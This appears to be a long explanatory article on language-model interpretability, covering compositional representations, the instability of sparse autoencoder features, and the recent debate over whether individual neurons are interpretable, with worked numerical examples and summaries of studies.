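dog ⊗ biter = (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)

man ⊗ victim = (3×1, 3×−1, 1×1, 1×−1) = (3, −3, 1, −1).

The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. Adding the bound pairs gives

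- dog bites man: (4, −2, 3, 1)
- man bites dog: (4, 2, 3, −1).

The two sentences now have different vectors, and we can work out who did what. To find the biter in "dog bites man", we multiply each pair of numbers by the biter's role vector, entry by entry, then add the products and divide by 2, the squared length of that role vector. The pair (4, −2) gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the pair (3, 1) gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the biter is (1, 2), the dog. The same steps with the victim's role vector give (3, 1), the man.

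In general, a structure that binds fillers fᵢ to roles rᵢ has the representation

s = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

This simple way of recovering a filler is exact if the role vectors are at right angles. If they overlap, the result includes traces of the other fillers, much as features interfere with each other in superposition. The vectors also grow quickly as sentences are nested. With 1,600 entries for each word and 10 for each role, a sentence takes 16,000 numbers, and a sentence used as a filler inside another sentence takes 160,000.

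Some trained networks seem to contain something similar. Researchers including Smolensky have approximated the representations of trained networks with tensor products, but usually on artificial tasks, according to Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*

### Parts that are present and parts that can be recovered

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder pointed out that a whole can be compositional in two ways. The written sentence "dog bites man" literally contains the word "dog", a kind of structure van Gelder called concatenative. In a functionally compositional representation, the parts need not appear in the whole, but there are reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back.

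A representation can let us recover the words of a phrase without having a separate part for each word. Gödel numbers, which logicians use to turn formulas into integers, are an example. Let "dog" be 1, "bites" be 2 and "man" be 3, and use these as powers of the first three primes. "Dog bites man" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "man bites dog" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. We can recover the words by factorising the number, but no digit of 2,250 stands for "dog". Smolensky's vectors are similar, because each entry of (4, −2, 3, 1) mixes a number for "dog" with a number for "man".

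Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a part can't cause anything if it can be recovered from a representation but isn't actually present in it. When a conventional program processes a sentence, the symbol for "dog" is in the computer's memory and can affect what happens next, whereas Smolensky's scheme contains only the four mixed numbers and no separate symbol for "dog".

This objection is too strong as a general claim, because a later layer can have weights that carry out the recovery step, in which case the dog's vector does affect the output. But recoverability alone doesn't guarantee this effect. Suppose the next layer uses only the first and third entries. These are 4 and 3 for both sentences, so the layer's output can't depend on who bit whom, even though an outside observer who reads all four entries can still recover the biter perfectly.

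Interpretability researchers train classifiers, called probes, to detect concepts in a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but researchers have to change the information to find out whether the model uses it.

### When the parts simply add up

Many decompositions, including sparse autoencoders, write an activation as a sum. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, give an exact way to see how much a plain sum leaves out. Suppose two factors describe a set of words, such as gender and royalty for "woman", "man", "queen" and "king". Any set of vectors for these words splits uniquely into

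w = average + gender part + royalty part + interaction.

For "woman", the interaction is

(woman − man − queen + king) / 4.

It is zero exactly when woman − man = queen − king, the well-known pattern in which adding the same vector takes "man" to "woman" and "king" to "queen".

The earlier example of "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" is the opposite case. If positive phrases score 1 and negative ones −1, the scores average 0 both overall and across the phrases containing each word, so the score comes entirely from the interaction between words.

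Interactions also determine how many dimensions a representation needs. For the earlier 1,000 objects, with ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, the vectors vary in at most 27 dimensions without interactions, nine for each attribute, and in up to 999 if every interaction is allowed.

Trager and colleagues also proved that two factors of the input can contribute separately to a model's predictions when each one multiplies the odds between any two possible outputs by an amount that doesn't depend on the other. For example, "royal" might make "throne" ten times as likely relative to "kitchen" whether the phrase describes a man or a woman. Whether a model has parts that add up therefore depends partly on the text it learned from.

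### Predicting a phrase from its halves

Liu and Neubig tested how close real phrases come to a sum. They took 823,000 phrases from a collection of English sentences annotated with grammatical structure, and split each phrase into its two immediate parts. They used four models that were already a few years old: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. For each model, they tried to predict the vector r(x) of a whole phrase from the vectors of its parts a and b:

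r(x) ≈ α₁r(a) + α₂r(b) + β.

Training sets the weights α₁ and α₂ and the constant vector β, which are the same for every phrase. In one version of BERT, the weights were 12 for the left part and 20 for the right, so the vector for "green eggs and ham" was roughly 12 times the vector for "green eggs" plus 20 times the one for "and ham", plus the constant. Only the direction of the result counted, not its length. Unequal weights preserve some information about order, because swapping the parts changes the sum.

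This formula usually predicted held-out phrases better than plain addition, either part alone, or a small neural network. The raw scores are inflated because these models' vectors all point in similar directions, so even a random phrase looks like a good match. When the researchers corrected for this by comparing each prediction with a random phrase, the formula still did best in most cases.

If the formula captured how meanings combine, it should predict idioms less well than ordinary phrases. The researchers asked three people to rate about 1,000 idioms and ordinary phrases as not, somewhat or fully compositional, and compared the ratings with how well the formula predicted each phrase. The rank correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. People also judged which part contributed more to a phrase's meaning. For "noble gas" they chose "gas", but RoBERTa's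 vector for the phrase was closer to "noble". Seven of the eight sets of vectors matched people's choices less than half the time.

These phrase vectors can be split into parts fairly well, but the parts don't reliably indicate meaning. A model that built the meaning of "gravy train" from "gravy" and "train" would fit the formula perfectly and get its meaning wrong. Some of the fit may also come from averaging rather than composition. Half of the vectors were averages over a phrase's tokens, and an average over a long phrase will resemble a mixture of the averages over its halves.

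### Joining pieces of words

Language models also have to combine tokens into words. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) studied 3,432 English words that exist in six models' vocabularies both as single tokens and as pairs of shorter ones, such as "limit" and "li" + "mit". They ran each piece through a model separately, added the two vectors, and compared the sum with the vector for the whole word.

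The sums need not lie in the same place as the whole words, so the researchers used 2,745 of the words to find the rotation that best matched one set to the other. They applied the same rotation to the remaining 687 words and checked how often the nearest whole word was the right one. Addition worked better than multiplying the vectors or taking their difference, but how well it worked depended on the model:

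- In Aya-expanse and Gemma 2, the match was good and lasted into the late layers.
- In Falcon and Qwen2.5, it was good in the early layers and fell in the later ones.
- In Llama 3 and 3.1, it was moderate before the first layer and disappeared almost immediately.

The same three patterns appeared in versions of these models without instruction training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The differences therefore seem to come from the original training on text.

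When the researchers gave the models both pieces together, the match became strong in Llama's middle layers. Llama may combine the pieces using attention, which it can't do when it processes each piece separately. A researcher who looked for Llama's word parts by adding separately computed vectors would wrongly conclude that it had none.

This may not be composition of meaning. "Li" and "mit" don't have meanings that add up to "limit", so a match between these pieces and the whole word must come from something else, perhaps spelling. But words with meaningful pieces, such as "prepared" and "hotpot", matched better than simple words in every model, as one would expect if meaning also plays a role.

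Peng and colleagues then trained a probe to tell whether a word has smaller meaningful parts, using only the sum of its two token vectors. The probe scored over 80% at every layer of every model, compared with about 56% for guessing. It worked even in the layers of Llama where the sums no longer matched the whole words, so the information was still recoverable when the representations were no longer easy to split.

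### Merging tokens inside the model

If a model forms a unified representation of each word or phrase at some layer, it should no longer need the separate tokens after that layer. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested this in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* by merging the tokens' vectors at a chosen layer and letting the model continue with the shorter sequence. For example, if a model read "mammal" as "m", "amm" and "al", they replaced the three vectors with their average, their sum, their largest values or the last vector alone. They also merged whole phrases, which they found with a parser.

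The models had to name a word from its definition, give a synonym, or give a more general term. The researchers used only questions that each model had answered correctly before the merging. This table shows how much accuracy the models lost on the definitions when the tokens of each word were averaged at different depths:

| Model | Near the start | A quarter of the way | Three quarters | Last layer |
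|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 9.2% | 4.9% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 23.5% | 16.2% | 31.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen 3B | 12.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 1.8% |

Averaging became nearly harmless only at the end, when little was left to compute. An earlier version, *Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2024), concluded that no specific layer combines tokens into unified representations of meaning. The researchers suggest that training to predict the next token rewards models for keeping tokens separate as long as possible. They also say that larger models are more fragile, but this does not always hold, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one.

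The table could also support a milder conclusion. In three of the four models, the damage shrinks steadily with depth, as one would expect if they put words together gradually. Besides removing separate tokens, merging changes the positions of everything that follows and gives the next layer a kind of vector that it never received in training. Llama 3 8B lost 99.97% of its accuracy when only the last token of each word was kept near the start of the model, which seems too large a drop to be explained by lost word meanings alone. Fine-tuning the models on the tasks also reduced most of the losses.

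So a researcher who wants to split a model into parts can't assume that one layer has a separate vector for each word or phrase. A part that stands for a phrase may have to cover several tokens and layers.

### Representations that don't lead to right answers

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what probes can recover from a model with what the model can do. They used three kinds of question. The first tests whether the adjective can be dropped. A runner who set a new record set a record, but police who arrested an alleged thief may not have arrested a thief. The second tests whether the noun can be replaced with a more general one. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. The third tests whether a compound word names a kind of the thing its last part names. A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat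 is not.

The researchers tested twelve models from four families, and the scores varied widely. On the questions about new records and alleged thieves, the basic 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 78 out of 100, and its instruction-trained version scored 18. On the questions about trenchcoats and turncoats, scores ranged from 45% to 96%, and larger models often did worse. Yet probes trained on the models' activations predicted the answers to the first two kinds of question better than chance throughout, and usually did best in the middle layers. For the trenchcoat and turncoat questions, the researchers compared the models' vectors directly and got similar results.

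One explanation is that the models build the right meaning but fail to use it. Dhar and colleagues say they haven't shown this, since they didn't change the activations and measure the effect. Both results also have simpler explanations. On the elephant questions, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, which is the score a model gets if half the right answers are "yes" and it gives the same answer every time. Those models may have failed to answer in the required form, in which case their scores don't measure composition. The probes may also have had an easier task than the models, because a probe that detects the word "alleged" can often predict the answer without any representation of an alleged thief.

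A decomposition built from these probes might therefore include a part labelled "this adjective cancels the noun" that plays no role in the model's answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, recommends the same check for features from sparse autoencoders, testing whether ablating or steering a feature reliably changes the linguistic behaviour it supposedly explains. The survey concludes from the evidence so far that models reuse some mechanisms across grammatical tasks, but that these mechanisms are spread out, depend on how common the words are, and remain only partly understood.

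### A network that composes

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, provide the clearest case of a network that combines parts and uses them. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with two layers for reading the input and two for writing the answer. Each problem defines new symbols and a new function, then asks the network to combine them. For example:

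- A = red, B = blue, C = green, D = pink
- A S D = pink red
- What is C S B?

The second line shows that S swaps its two symbols, so the answer is "blue green". The network scored 98% on 2,000 problems whose combinations of definitions had not appeared in training.

The researchers traced the answer back through the attention heads and found five steps:

1. One head marks each symbol in the definitions with its position in the question. C gets "first" and B gets "third" (S is second).
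2. Another head copies these marks from symbols to colours. Green is now "first" and blue is "third".
3. Other heads mark the colours in the worked example of S with the positions of their symbols there. Pink came from D, so it gets "third", and red came from A, so it gets "first".
4. To write the first word of the answer, a head reads the mark on the first colour in that example, which is "third".
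5. The output head finds the colour marked "third" in the question, which is blue, and writes it. Repeating steps 4 and 5 for the second word gives green.

The position marks work much like Smolensky's roles, and the colours are the fillers. Later heads also depend on the marks, so they are more than something an observer can recover. When Tang and colleagues ablated the head that makes the marks in step 1, along with another that does a similar job, the marks disappeared from those later heads.

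This is good evidence against the claim that neural networks can't have structured representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the network has just learned to implement a symbolic program, and the researchers did write out its algorithm as one. But training produced that program without anyone designing it. It is less clear whether language models learn similar programs from ordinary text, because this network was tiny and was trained only on this kind of problem.

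### Concepts that are not single directions

So far, each part has been a direction, with one number measuring how active it is. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports concepts that don't fit this description. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the vectors for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months of the year.

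A circle suits days because the week repeats. If Monday is at 0 degrees, each later day is another 51.4 degrees (360/7) around. Adding two days means turning by 102.9 degrees, which takes Saturday to Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. But describing a point on the circle takes two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and neither means much alone. The cosine is about 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a researcher who looks only at the cosine direction can't tell them apart.

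Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions reducible if we can rotate and shift it so that it splits into pieces that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent pieces of a location, while breeds of dog are pieces that never occur together. If no rotation and shift can split the feature this way, it is irreducible and we should treat it as one part. Real data never meets these conditions exactly, so the researchers had to measure how reducible each feature was.

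The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the day prompts and 143 of the month prompts right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. They then moved the day's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation at that token with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

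GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Its circle of days is clear and well ordered, but doesn't help it count days. GPT-2 may use the circle for something else, but we can't tell what from the shape alone.

Later work has cast doubt on how much the circle means. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the points between the days mean anything. If the circle represents time continuously, a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday might mean late on Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had found some support for this, because "very late on" moved a day's vector towards the next day.

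In the new experiments, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors moved in the same way, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the vectors about as far. The researchers also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the vector for Wednesday up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The hour the model predicted changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They had also found a direction off the circle by comparing early and late times, and moving the vector the same distance in that direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

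The spaces didn't represent uncertainty between two days either. As a sentence became less definite about the day, its vector moved towards the centre of the circle while staying in line with one of the days. When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector around the circle at an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes, but Gupta and colleagues saw them only when they moved the vector at a layer close to the model's output.

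In Llama, the days behave more like seven separate symbols arranged in a circle than like a dial, so it would be reasonable to split the representation into one part for each day. The circle may come from correlations in the training text, which other studies have found can produce such shapes. Llama may not use the circle to add days. Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about concepts that repeat. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which moving a day around the circle changed the answer, because later layers can use the circle to identify the day without rotating it to do the addition.

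The days of the week are also easy to represent with separate symbols, because there are only seven. Researchers have reported curved representations of numbers and colours too, but Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested whether the spaces between colours mean anything.

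## Do different methods find the same parts?

A researcher can describe Llama's representation of the days of the week as one circle or as seven separate symbols. Gupta and colleagues could choose between these descriptions because they studied a single concept in depth. Researchers study most parts far less closely and usually accept whatever their method returns. If a larger dictionary or a different random seed would have returned other parts, the parts they found may reflect the method rather than the model.

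Two methods can find different parts and both describe the model correctly, just as grid coordinates and a distance and bearing can both locate the same point on a map. The disagreement becomes a problem when people want to rely on a list of parts. For example, an auditor who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary has learned little if a second dictionary of the same model contains one.

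Methods can also agree and be wrong, because they may share a bias. Two sparse autoencoders with the same sparsity penalty may both learn a single "red cube" feature even if the model represents redness and cubes separately.

### Splitting and absorption

Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder's dictionary holds, and broad features split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three base64 features, which were active on letters, on digits, and on strings that decode to ordinary text.

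Few people would have thought to look for that last distinction, so splitting can reveal something real. But splitting also makes the number of base64 features found in the model depend on the size of the dictionary.

Absorption is a more serious problem. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues looked for features that respond to a word's first letter. They found one that responded to words starting with S but not to "short", which had a feature of its own.

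This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let s be a direction for starting with S and t a direction for everything specific to the word "short", and suppose they have length 1 and are at right angles. The vector for "short" is then s + t. If each direction has its own feature, both features have strength 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points along s + t needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore reduces the penalty by learning this combined feature and switching off the general one on "short". The encoder can switch off the general feature by measuring activations along s − t, which gives 1 for a vector containing s without t, and 0 for s + t.

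A person who looks at the texts that activate the general feature will see only words that start with S, and will describe it that way. Those texts can't reveal that the description is wrong about "short", which doesn't activate the feature. A feature for dangerous requests could similarly miss the one type of request that has its own feature.

### Looking for a canonical list

In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders find what they called canonical units. A list of canonical units would be unique and complete, and its features would be atomic, meaning that they don't break down further. Prime factors are similar, since 12 can be written as 3 × 4 or 2 × 6 but has only one factorisation into primes. Two of the researchers, Neel Nanda and Curt Tigges, later took different positions in the dispute over neurons.

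To test completeness, the researchers added features from a large dictionary to a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of activations, so they carried information it lacked. Others overlapped with features already there and could replace them. A small dictionary is therefore incomplete, and no size obviously guarantees that nothing is missing.

To test whether features are atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder often split them into sensible pieces. A feature for Einstein, for example, became roughly the sum of features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

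The Einstein feature isn't necessarily a mistake. A model needs information about Einstein that isn't true of other famous German scientists, much as a speaker has to learn an idiom whole. Both levels may be useful, and Leask and colleagues suggested choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. That is reasonable advice for someone using a tool, but it means abandoning the idea that the tool will show which parts the model has.

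### Changing only the random seed

An autoencoder starts from random numbers and improves them step by step, so two runs can learn different features even with the same data and dictionary size. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. They matched features from different runs that pointed in similar directions and found that only 30% of the features were shared.

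At that rate, two runs together produce about 223,000 different features, and a third would probably add more. Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in three language models. Autoencoders with the kind of sparsity penalty that Bricken and colleagues used were more stable than a newer design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

A low overlap could have two causes. Perhaps the model has far more real features than the dictionary has room for, and each run finds a different selection, which would make the features incomplete. Or perhaps many ways of dividing up the same activations score equally well in training, and the seed determines which one a run finds, which would make the features arbitrary. The 30% figure is compatible with both. A stable count wouldn't settle it either, because runs can find the same number of components without finding the same ones. Parameter decomposition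 kept finding about the same number, but no one showed that the components themselves matched.

### Random models and random features

Readable features don't by themselves show what a model has learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and had a language model describe the features and test the descriptions. The random models' features scored about as well as those of trained models.

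Bricken and colleagues shuffled a model's weights and could make little sense of most of the resulting features, which seems to contradict this result. But they too found features for single tokens, such as "file". A random network still passes along information about the current word, and "active on the word 'file'" is an easy description to write and to check. A dictionary with many such features can have a high average score even if it contains nothing that the model computed.

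Heap and colleagues drew this narrower conclusion when they revised the paper in January 2026. They said that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but that the usual average scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has found them. They suggested that text may already consist of many sparse, overlapping features, and that a random network largely preserves these. They recommended comparing every result with a suitable random model.

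In 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and held part of the autoencoder, such as its feature directions, at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked about as well for editing the model's behaviour. A high score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a feature's direction.

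Some individual features pass tests that random ones should fail. Ablating the Arabic feature made the model worse at Arabic specifically, and swapping Texas features for California ones made it output "Sacramento". But these tests support only the features researchers chose to examine, and most features in a dictionary have never been tested this way.

### Groups of neurons that share members

One way to keep features closer to the model is to build them from neurons that are active together. In 2025 Or Shafran, Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva did this with a method called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They put a layer's neuron activations in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as

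A ≈ ZY, with every entry of Y at least 0.

Each column of Z describes a group of neurons, and the matching row of Y shows how active the group is on each token. Y has no negative entries, so groups can't cancel each other out by being active in negative amounts.

Suppose that Monday activates neurons 1 and 2, and Tuesday activates neurons 1 and 3. (The example is invented.) The two groups are

Monday = (1, 1, 0), Tuesday = (1, 0, 1).

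Neuron 1 belongs to both, so it could stand for weekdays in general, while neurons 2 and 3 specify the day. The researchers found such overlaps between related concepts. They could also combine fine concepts into broader ones by applying the method again to the groups. They steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better with these groups than with features from sparse autoencoders.

Splitting is easier to explain if concepts have levels. A method with room for only a few parts will find "weekday", and one with more room will find "Monday" and "Tuesday". Neither set is wrong, so there is no single right dictionary size. Levels don't explain why the parts also change with the random seed, because two runs with the same dictionary size should still find the same parts.

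### The return to neurons

A model's neurons are already part of it, so identifying them doesn't require choosing a dictionary size or a random seed. This would settle much of the argument if individual neurons were interpretable, but researchers had mostly given up on interpreting them by 2023.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (November 2025), Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research lab, reported that circuits made of neurons were as small and as faithful as circuits made of autoencoder features. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the entries of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the token, and each entry mixes the contributions of many neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect.

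Researchers found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verb agree with the subject. They also tested questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, and found small sets of neurons that handle steps such as going from the city to its state. Lindsey and colleagues had already found the same intermediate step in Claude using transcoder features. This is one of the better cases of two methods agreeing, although the models were different and the methods agreed on a step in the reasoning, not on individual parts.

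The claim became famous in October 2026, when Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its own evidence. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent models each neuron measures the token's vector x in two ways and multiplies the results:

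a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x).

Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU returns almost zero for very negative numbers and almost the number itself for large positive ones. If g · x is 3, SiLU returns about 2.86. If u · x is 2, the activation is 2.86 × 2, or about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector to the token's vector. If u · x is −2, the neuron subtracts 5.7 times its output vector instead. The activation can therefore be positive on some texts and negative on others, pushing the prediction in opposite directions.

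Counting poles makes neurons look simpler than counting whole neurons would. A neuron with one job on each side counts as two clean poles, but a person still has to learn both jobs. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of being clean, both poles would be clean in 81% of neurons.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to what he calls recursive generalization: as a neuron develops during training, it grows offshoots in nearby directions. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might think the neuron combined unrelated things. Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron would combine things because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related.

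His best evidence comes from image models. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. When he retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were readable. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. If a lack of room forced networks to combine unrelated concepts, the smaller versions should have been less readable, but their neurons only covered broader categories.

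The evidence from language models is less direct. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable. That figure and the 90% come from different models and different standards. The blogger thezvi, who considers the essay good work, warns against treating the increase as a like-for-like improvement. A closer comparison is with Cammarata's new result for GPT-2 XL, where he finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons, according to Hindustan Times. The model hasn't changed since 2023, so the difference must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both.

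None of this rules out superposition in language models. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes a 2025 study by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, who examined the vectors that OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia use to score possible next tokens. There are tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, and the vectors overlap about as much as the researchers' theory predicts. Neurons could still be readable despite such overlap. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons that write to a vector with 1,600 entries, so their output vectors have to overlap even if every neuron has a single function.

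### How many neurons does a model need?

The argument over Cammarata's essay combines several independent claims. One is that a model uses only a few of its neurons at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept only the most strongly activated neurons in the experts that the router had chosen and set the rest to zero. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of these activations raised prediction loss by 2.9%.

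Tigges and colleagues call this 2.9% change in loss modest, but small changes in loss can matter. In the much smaller model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into parameter components, a 4.8% rise in loss was equivalent to stopping training 27% of the way through. The models are too different for an exact comparison, but the 2.9% change could mean that some of what the model learned last is missing.

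The experiment also didn't cover Qwen3.6's shared expert, which processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an unreviewed forum post, recalculated the result with the shared expert included. Under Goodfire's rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same loss.

The same post extends the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, inneratom-ai measured the smallest share of neurons that would keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every family of dense models the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3, for instance, it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number that the model needed for each token still rose about 20-fold:

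| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports the idea that most of a model's parts go unused on any one text, but the rising number means more work for anyone who wants to read the parts that remain. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need about 800 hours to go through the 286,000 neurons behind one token in the largest Gemma 3 model.

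Explaining a single behaviour may take far fewer neurons. The roughly 100 neurons that control verb agreement are a small fraction of those needed to predict text in general, because the circuit only has to account for the choice between two verb forms. As with the circuits of Bushnaq and colleagues, such a small set may fail an adversarial test.

Neurons in experts may look selective partly because of the router. They respond strongly to only a few distinct tokens, but each neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router and got neurons that looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai concluded that much of the selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. That may not hold for the model Goodfire tested, where a token's expert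 depends much less on which token it is.

### Does each neuron have a short description?

A model could use few neurons at a time and still have neurons that nobody can describe. The post by inneratom-ai doesn't address this possibility, despite its title. Cammarata's 90% figure has yet to be tested.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what the observer regards as one thing. For example, one neuron in the audit responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period. Cammarata thinks the exact score matters little. When he considers only strong activations in the small samples he has studied more closely, he puts the share nearer to 97%.

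IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda finds this standard too loose, thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic, and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Christopher Potts of Stanford is harsher and considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

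Loose standards are a real worry, because a clever person can find something in common between almost any two things. We can test a proposed meaning by using it to predict new cases. Cammarata's V-shape explanation of the neuron for cats and cars does fairly well on this test, because it fits two results that "cats and cars" wouldn't have predicted. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it.

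Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs also make sense once someone translates those inputs. One neuron in a frontier model responded to "pr", to base64 strings in web addresses, and to some Bengali. In extracts that thezvi reproduces, Cammarata says the decoded addresses contained words with "pr".

Tigges and colleagues avoid part of the argument by grouping a neuron's activations by what they do in the model. For each activation, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use it, and activations with similar connections form a mode. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but report that the number of modes is small.

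Another way to avoid it is to look at what a neuron writes instead of what it responds to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but an automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

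This standard differs from Cammarata's and is easier to meet in the case of "John". A neuron could respond to password crackers and Gospels for separate reasons and still meet it, because the neuron promotes the same word each time. That may be enough to predict what the neuron does to the output, but a person still needs to know about both subjects to predict when it will be active.

### Do the descriptions explain the model's behaviour?

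Even an accurate description of a neuron may leave out what matters for the model's output. In a detection test, one of several tests Tigges and colleagues ran on their descriptions, a judge model read a description and decided whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text.

The judge would be less useful in practice than that suggests, because strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of each kind. Among 1,000 passages, it will usually flag the right one along with about 50 others, so only about 2% of the passages it flags will be correct. Random text is also an easy comparison. If a description says "Colorado" but the neuron responds only to Colorado towns, a judge can still tell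 a passage about Colorado from a recipe.

The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its real activations with ones that a judge had guessed from the description, token by token. If L₀ is the loss without the neuron, L₁ the loss with the guessed activations, and L₂ the lowest loss that such a replacement could achieve, the score is

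(L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L₂).

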